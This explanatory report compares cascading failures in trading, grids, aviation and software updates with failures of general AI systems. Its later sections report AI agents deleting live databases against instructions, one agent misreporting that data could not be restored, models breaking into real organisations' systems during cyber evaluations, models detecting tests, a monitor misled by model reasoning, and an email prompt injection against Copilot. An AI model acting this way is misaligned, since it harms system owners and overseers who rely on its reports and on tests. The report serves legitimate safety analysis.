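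Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, had a software failure on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's later order against the firm, a technician had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. A setting that turned on the new software also turned on a defunct function on the eighth server, which sent out orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled.

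Knight received 212 customer orders for the affected system and carried out more than four million trades in 45 minutes. Before the market opened, its computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While looking for the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those began to send faulty orders too, before staff eventually switched the system off. Knight lost more than $460 million and survived only because a group of investors bought a large stake in it.

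The faulty orders moved the prices of dozens of shares but didn't set off a general crash. Knight had to bear nearly all the losses because the exchanges cancelled trades in only six shares.

### The CrowdStrike update and the outages of November 2026

In most of these cases, one failure caused another, but on 19 July 2024 millions of computers failed separately for the same reason. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a small file to help its software recognise attacks. The file required the software to check 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. The software tried to read the missing piece from memory it couldn't use. Because it runs in the core of Windows, this crashed the whole computer.

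CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet downloaded it. Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. The affected computers crashed again each time they restarted, so staff often had to go from one machine to the next and delete the file by hand.

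The fault didn't pass from computer to computer, so the model's R doesn't describe the crashes themselves. But it did spread within some organisations. Delta Air Lines lost track of where its crews were and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main competitors recovered much sooner. This suggests that an airline's recovery time depends heavily on its own systems, even when the fault comes from outside.

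The outages of November 2026 raised the question of whether several failures had a common cause. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list seven within a week:

| Date | Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer |
| 13 November | FAA | A network fault |
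| 16 November | United Airlines | A fault in its own system |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical problem |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance |

The government and the companies say there is no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Coincidence is more plausible than it may seem. If newsworthy outages occurred at random, twice a week on average, about one year in five would include a week with seven or more. Reporters also pay more attention to outages after a big one, so they may report some they would otherwise have ignored.

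AI had an indirect role in at least one case. It had helped people find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were rushing to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems did not restart properly after installing such fixes. Microsoft said that its outage was not caused by AI. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite no similar explanation for the other five, so rushed patching is a danger but doesn't explain the whole cluster.

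### Load shedding

A defence against cascades can lower R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, or slow the spread enough for people to act. Load shedding lowers R by deliberately disconnecting some customers. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. If it falls too far, generators disconnect, which worsens the shortage. To prevent this, automatic switches cut off one group of customers after another until supply and demand match.

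Load shedding works well against sudden shortages. In August 2019, Britain lost two large power stations and some smaller generators almost at once after a lightning strike. Load shedding cut off more than a million customers, and nearly all of them had power again within an hour. Rail passengers waited much longer because some trains had shut down in response to the low frequency and needed a technician to restart them. In July 2021, a fire in southern France cut Spain and Portugal off from the rest of the European grid. Load shedding stopped the fall in frequency, and operators reconnected the two countries in just over half an hour.

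Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025 even though automatic protection disconnected customers in both countries. Disconnecting customers could not lower the high voltage and may have raised it, since lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltages. The investigating panel also warned that current schemes can disconnect rooftop solar panels along with the customers, which removes some of the supply that the grid needs. It recommended automatic control of shunt reactors and emergency plans that react to fast changes in voltage.

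Operators can also cut power to some customers before a cascade starts. Investigators estimated that FirstEnergy might have prevented the 2003 blackout by disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron in time. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts, about forty times as much. But operators have no reason to black out part of a city if they don't know that lines have failed.

### Trading halts

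A trading halt gives people time to check whether a price makes sense and to raise money to buy. The five-second pause in 2010 is the best evidence that even a short halt can stop a fall driven by automatic trading, because prices began to rise so soon afterwards. A single case can't prove this, and prices might have recovered anyway.

American regulators have since introduced halts for individual shares that move too far too fast, and have tightened the limits for the whole market. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 now stops all share trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The halts worked as planned and trading resumed in an orderly way, but prices fell further on some of those days because investors still had good reasons to sell.

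Trading halts can also make a disruption worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. Investors apparently hurried to sell before they lost the chance. On the rule's fourth day, the market closed after less than half an hour, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, so traders could not price some funds properly while those shares were not trading. A halt is therefore most useful when it covers related markets together and its limits are far enough from normal prices that traders don't rush to trade before it begins.

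### Manual fallback

People can often keep a system running by hand, though more slowly. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations, switched the breakers back on by hand and restored power within about six hours. In both air traffic failures, controllers got every plane down safely.

The usual limit is how much work staff can handle. If airlines file 400 flight plans an hour and staff can enter 60, the backlog grows by 340 an hour, so the only way to stay safe is to cut the number of flights. Stored data can delay the cuts, as it did in Britain, but only until the data runs out.

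People must also know when they need the fallback. FirstEnergy's operators still had telephones and some direct readings from the grid, but they did not know their alarms had failed and relied on them for more than an hour. A simple remedy is to have the monitoring system send a regular signal while it is working, and have a separate device sound an alarm if the signal stops.

### Staged updates

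A company can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, and it now does the same with small files like this one, which it used to send to everyone at once.

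The evidence for staged release comes mainly from cases like this one, in which the fault appeared immediately. Staging gives less protection against faults that appear only under special conditions. CrowdStrike's main software had contained the mismatch between 20 and 21 items since February 2024, even though it had gone through a staged release. The mismatch caused no failure until July because no earlier file had made the software read the 21st item. Microsoft's defect similarly stayed hidden from the summer until November.

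Staging also means old and new versions run side by side, so engineers have to make sure they are compatible. Knight's disaster was in effect an accidental staged update, in which seven servers ran the new software while the eighth reacted completely differently to the same setting.

Security patches pose the hardest problem because delaying them is also risky. Google reported in November 2026 that attackers were using AI to study patches and work out which flaws they fix. If a company patches 1% of its machines on Monday and the rest on Thursday, the other 99% are exposed for three days to anyone who has read the patch. If it patches them all on Monday, a faulty patch can disable all of them at once.

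## How failures of general systems differ from failures of narrow ones

Power grids, flight-planning software and trading programs each do one kind of job, so engineers can roughly predict what a fault might damage. A general AI system may write a program, answer a customer and clean up a database on the same day. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argued in 2016 that general systems would fail in more ways than narrow ones, and that humanity might not survive a single failure of a sufficiently capable one. Most of the evidence relevant to their argument dates from 2025 and 2026.

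### Yampolskiy's argument

The argument has six steps:

1. A general system can do what all narrow systems do, so it can fail in all the ways they fail.
2. Those failures can combine, and the system can also produce "superfailures" that no narrow system has.
3. Its mistakes can affect everything it can reach.
4. Every safety mechanism eventually fails.
5. If the system is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, one failure may end humanity, so nobody gets a second attempt.
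6. A low failure rate is therefore not enough. The number of failures has to be zero, which the paper considers impossible.

In computer security, by contrast, a company that loses data to hackers can repair its defences and carry on.

A general system takes on the tasks of narrow systems, but it doesn't have to make the same mistakes. A language model sometimes gets long sums wrong when it works unaided, but rarely does when it uses a calculator program. Wider knowledge can also remove a fault. Uber's software in Tempe made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, a behavior that any system trained on ordinary writing about cities would have come across. But a general system can also fail in ways that a narrow one can't. For example, it could email a customer's records to a stranger, which a chess program can't do.

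The claim about combinations is better supported. An agent with ten tools, such as email, a web browser and a payment account, has 45 possible pairs of tools and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Most are harmless, but testers can't try them all in every situation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a case in which security researchers got Microsoft's Copilot assistant to reveal a user's private information by hiding instructions in an email. Reading email and looking up files are both useful, but they became dangerous when Copilot did both at a stranger's request.

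The damage a mistake can do depends on what the system can access. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although the software investor Jason Lemkin, who was trying it out, had told it to change nothing. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit began to separate customers' live databases from the copies used for development. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which carries an AI-generated summary, a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task at the company PocketOS in April 2026 and deleted both the database and its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours. A backup that the same agent can delete is vulnerable to common-cause failure, as the second measuring unit on Ariane 5 was.

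### From "every system fails" to "one failure is final"

Even if every system eventually fails, it doesn't follow that any failure will be final. That conclusion needs four more premises:

- The fault makes the system do something extremely harmful, rather than stop or produce nonsense.
- The system has enough access and power to do it, or can get them.
- Nobody can stop it in time.
- People can't recover afterwards.

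Let f be the share of failures that meet all four conditions. If f stays constant and failures are independent, the formula for failure-free tests gives a chance of about 1 − e^(−fn) that at least one of n failures is final. This chance stays at zero if f is zero, and reaches 10% after about 105,000 failures if f is one in a million. The argument therefore depends on the size of f, which can't be inferred from the rule that every system eventually fails, because that rule concerns only n.

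Experience puts only a weak limit on f. The AI Incident Database had listed about 1,600 incidents by the end of July 2026, and none was final. By the same formula, we can be 95% confident only that f is below about one in 530. This limit applies only to systems like those in the database, most of which could not have caused a catastrophe. The record also could not include an incident that ended humanity, because nobody would have survived to add it.

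The paper also treats general systems and superintelligent ones as if they were the same. Today's language models are general but not superintelligent. They have failed many thousands of times, and developers have corrected many of the faults. The claim that there is "only one chance" can therefore apply, at most, to much more capable systems. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also treat safety as all or nothing, while developers treat recovery as a separate question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

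Stronger support for their worry comes from the reason experts consider present models safe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The reviewers, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, agreed that the risk was low for models as of July 2026, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or training. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's own report. The company could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing.

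A second review had much more access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from AI that does AI research was low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If people are safe mainly because a system can't do much harm, that protection weakens as the system improves. So f may well be rising from a very low level, though neither review shows how high it could go.

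### Requirements that nobody can complete

Enforcing a one-sentence rule about the beam and the turntable could have prevented the worst Therac-25 overdoses, but nobody can write a comparable rule for an assistant that has to do whatever a user reasonably asks. Ezell and colleagues point out that even a request for "a concise summary" is open to interpretation, unlike a request for three sentences.

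The number of things a person might do with a chatbot has no clear limit, so testers have to guess which uses matter. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example. Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to behave bizarrely in long conversations. The failure seems obvious in hindsight, but the developers had evidently not expected anyone to exchange more than a handful of messages with the chatbot.

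Average accuracy can also hide how a system fails. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of tasks. The first always fails at the same tenth of them, such as anything involving dates, while the second fails at random. Users can learn not to give the first agent tasks that involve dates. The second will succeed ten times in a row only 35% of the time. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, describes a paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others ask developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

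Engineers can still write exact requirements for what a general system can access or change. "The agent cannot change the live database" has a clear meaning, and ordinary access controls can enforce it whatever the model does. For a small enough program, such as the seL4 kernel, engineers can even prove that one part can't interfere with another. This is the most promising kind of guarantee for general systems, but it covers only the harms that somebody thinks to list, and restricting an agent's access also limits the useful work it can do.

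### One model with many users

When one human accountant makes an error, other accountants usually don't make the same error that day. Companies that use the same AI model lose this protection. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious AI failure on any day. If their failures are independent, an average of one company fails per day, and ten or more fail on the same day about once in nine million days. If they all use one model and a single fault affects them all, every company fails on about one day in 1,000 and none fail on the other days. The average number of failures is the same, but when every company fails at once, there may be nobody left to take over the work.

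In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, because several changes to the training had each looked beneficial and may have caused the problem in combination. The repair was quick because everyone used the same model, so one correction reached all of them.

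Buying models from different companies helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement is probably due to questions with one particularly tempting wrong answer, rather than to anything the models share, but the reason makes little difference to a company that wants a backup. Eckhardt and Lee's result about inputs that every team finds hard applies to models too.

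Shared errors also weaken AI systems that check other AI systems. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. The text a monitor reviews can also mislead it. One monitor that Anthropic ran on the record of a serious incident missed it because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the events as a simulation. The same monitor caught the other incidents it checked, and Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

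### Actions outside the assigned task

A narrow system can do harm only through the few actions its designers gave it. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian could only steer, brake and accelerate. An AI agent with a computer can pursue its goal in ways that nobody foresaw, including ways that intrude on someone else's property.

In the summer of 2026, several developers found that their AI models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) describes the two technical reports that followed. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, and Anthropic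 later found a fourth case. *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* (Risky Bulletin, 2026) covers a similar case at Meta. Google confirmed in September that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

The cases at Anthropic happened during exercises in which the company told its models to break into a fictional target. It also told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, a model affected 15 outside systems and gained access to a security company's database. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational mistakes, because the models had written that everything was simulated. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had discounted good evidence to the contrary and been reckless. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but when researchers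 re-ran that case from earlier points, the model usually carried on.

The models failed to show restraint while trying to finish the exercise. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals of their own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

The frequency of such behaviour is hard to estimate. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found only these four incidents this severe. The models could not reach the internet in most of those records, so the resulting rate of about one in 120 million is a poor guide to how often a model with a connection would misuse it. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the worst case in a simulation, the model responsible took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The conditions were unusual, and the models lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic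 considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

Agents can cause harm even without a configuration error. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access to test their hacking skills, and in a few runs the agents went beyond the task and acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. Agents can also cause trouble through the volume of their activity. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, found agents editing its test pages and sending "hundreds of thousands of data queries" to one of its services. Willison guesses that a developer was training them to do research.

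### Tests that a system may recognise

A brake works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but a language model can detect that a situation looks artificial and may then behave differently. When the AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it acts as people intend) in 96% of cases. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening, and acknowledges that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that agents will always behave as intended.

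In a hypothetical worst case, a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but never when it detects signs of a test. If it detects them in 96% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.2% of tests, and the testers will underestimate its rate of misbehavior by a factor of 25. More tests of the same kind won't correct the error, because the model will detect signs of a test just as often.

The 96% doesn't show that the model's suspicions made it behave better. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that acts recklessly when it believes it is in an exercise is safe only if it never mistakes the real world for one, and Anthropic's models had made that mistake.

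Narrow systems can also recognise tests if someone programs them to. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Because engineers had deliberately written this behaviour into the software, investigators could find the code and prove what it did. A language model can recognise a test without anyone programming it to, and its developers can't simply read its code to see how it does so.

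Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not reveal behaviour as serious as that in the four incidents. It had never run a test that looked partly real and partly simulated and had no legitimate solution. It has since added one, but expects that other gaps remain.

### What general AI controls in power, aviation and markets

How much harm a general system could do also depends on what people connect it to. A system that advises leaves the decision and the action to a person. One that acts with approval prepares an action and carries it out once a person agrees. One that acts alone carries out the action before people find out about it.

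In practice, there is no sharp line between a system that gives advice or asks for approval and one that acts alone. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns an agent at Meta whose advice reportedly exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have seen it. Many users of coding agents approve almost every request, which comes close to letting the system act alone.

**Power.** In public examples, AI is mostly used for advice. Staff at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, use generative AI to search its documents. In 2025 California's grid operator planned to test generative AI software for analysing reports of equipment outages. The protective relays and load-shedding switches that act within a fraction of a second are narrow devices with fixed rules. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint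 guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. They said that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions there, that people should remain responsible, and that systems should fail safely if the AI goes wrong. The guidance doesn't measure what operators actually do.

The FAA uses language models to look for patterns of risk in aviation incident reports. The agency's 2024 plan for AI in aircraft starts with lower-risk uses and treats systems that keep learning in service as a separate, harder problem. Europe's aviation regulator proposed guidance in November 2025 for AI that assists people or works alongside them, and left more autonomous AI for later. Some aircraft can already act alone in an emergency. In December 2025, Garmin's Autoland system landed a small plane near Denver after the plane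 lost cabin pressure. But Autoland is a narrow system, built and certified only for emergency landings.

Automated trading in financial markets is old, and some of it uses AI. The exchange company Nasdaq, for example, has a learning program that only adjusts the waiting time for one type of order. General models are newer to finance. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, three-quarters of financial firms used AI. Foundation models, the broad type that includes language models, made up 17% of the uses. Only 2% of all uses involved fully autonomous decisions, so general AI acting alone made up at most 2%. The survey counted uses rather than the money at stake, and it predates most of today's agents. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that firms relying on the same few models could misjudge the same risks and make similar trades. The European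 Central Bank had raised similar concerns about reliance on a few suppliers.

| | General AI advises | General AI acts with approval | General AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Document search, outage reports | No public example of live control | No public example of live control |
| Aviation | Analysis of safety reports | No public example in flight or traffic control | No public example in flight or traffic control |
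| Markets | Research and analysis | Some uses, extent unclear | At most 2% of AI uses in the 2024 UK survey; some cryptocurrency bots |

The lack of examples is only moderate evidence that none exist, because operators rarely publish details of their control systems. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that agents "may be used" in critical infrastructure and financial services, but gives no figures.

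General AI also affects these systems without being directly connected to them, because programmers use it to write and repair the software that grids, airlines and banks run. An operator that forbids AI in its control room could still depend on code that an AI wrote. The wave of urgent patches in November 2026, for flaws that AI had helped to find, contributed to an outage at the NSA.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

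Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" makes the strongest case against Yampolskiy's conclusion. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people kept control of them. They expect capabilities to keep growing, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world. A very capable system without access to money, machines or accounts has little power, so people can limit the danger by limiting that access.

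They expect adoption to be slow where errors are costly. An organisation will normally want to see a system do minor jobs well before letting it make important decisions. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, largely because each stage had to be safe enough to justify the next. Companies with a poor attitude to safety also tend to lose out. Uber sold its self-driving unit, Cruise lost its permits and then closed, and Waymo, the most cautious of the three, leads the industry.

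They prefer methods from older engineering, such as automatic shutdown at set limits, reversible actions, and giving each program only the access it needs, to having a person approve every action. That person would end up approving actions without really checking them. They also want society to be able to absorb a failure and recover from it.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker point out that people are general intelligences too, and that thousands of years of law, religion and education have not made them safe. But societies have survived unsafe people because most individuals can't do unlimited damage. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also observe that "truly powerful dictators" commit the worst crimes, which suggests that concentrated power is a large part of the danger.

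The accident record supports much of the normal-technology view. Trading halts and the separation between power grids have contained serious failures. Waymo has expanded gradually and had a low injury rate. Replit's customer got his data back. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Other cases count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program from the company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They use the case to explain why hospitals adopt complex AI slowly, but hundreds of hospitals had adopted this program before outside researchers exposed its weakness. PocketOS gave an agent the means to delete its live data and backups, apparently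 without first building up trust slowly, as the essay expects.

The incidents of 2026 are a bigger problem for the essay, which attributes the risks mainly to the use of AI rather than its development. During testing by their developers, these models entered other people's systems, so cautious customers could not have protected the victims. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson that an attacker can misuse a new capability at once, without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. They rely on defences such as patching and screening to limit misuse, and slow adoption does not strengthen that argument. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and accept that an agent in control of almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale.

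*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI's later effects will resemble those of past technologies. The objection is correct, and it applies equally to the accident record. The record of Therac-25 machines, power grids and robotaxis is good evidence that faults survive long periods of successful use and that backups fail together, as Yampolskiy would expect. It is equally good evidence that people can usually stop a failing machine and repair the damage. But none of those machines could look for a way round the people trying to stop it, so the record doesn't show how well people could stop a much more capable system.

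Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the danger may turn out to be zero. Similarly, when astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and better measurements could settle which. They also argue that nobody can put a sound probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no comparable past events to count. This is a fair criticism of precise forecasts of doom, but it is equally a reason not to be confident that the danger is zero.

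The two views lead to different policies on who should have powerful AI. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose restricting it to a few companies. Controls on nuclear weapons depended on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, and AI has no equivalent material. If most applications relied on a few approved models, one flaw could also affect them all. Kapoor and Narayanan want many competing models, including ones anyone can download, but acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also consider a ban on general AI unworkable, and think people could get most of the benefits from narrow systems. Early warning systems, compulsory failure reporting and protection for whistleblowers would be useful under either view.
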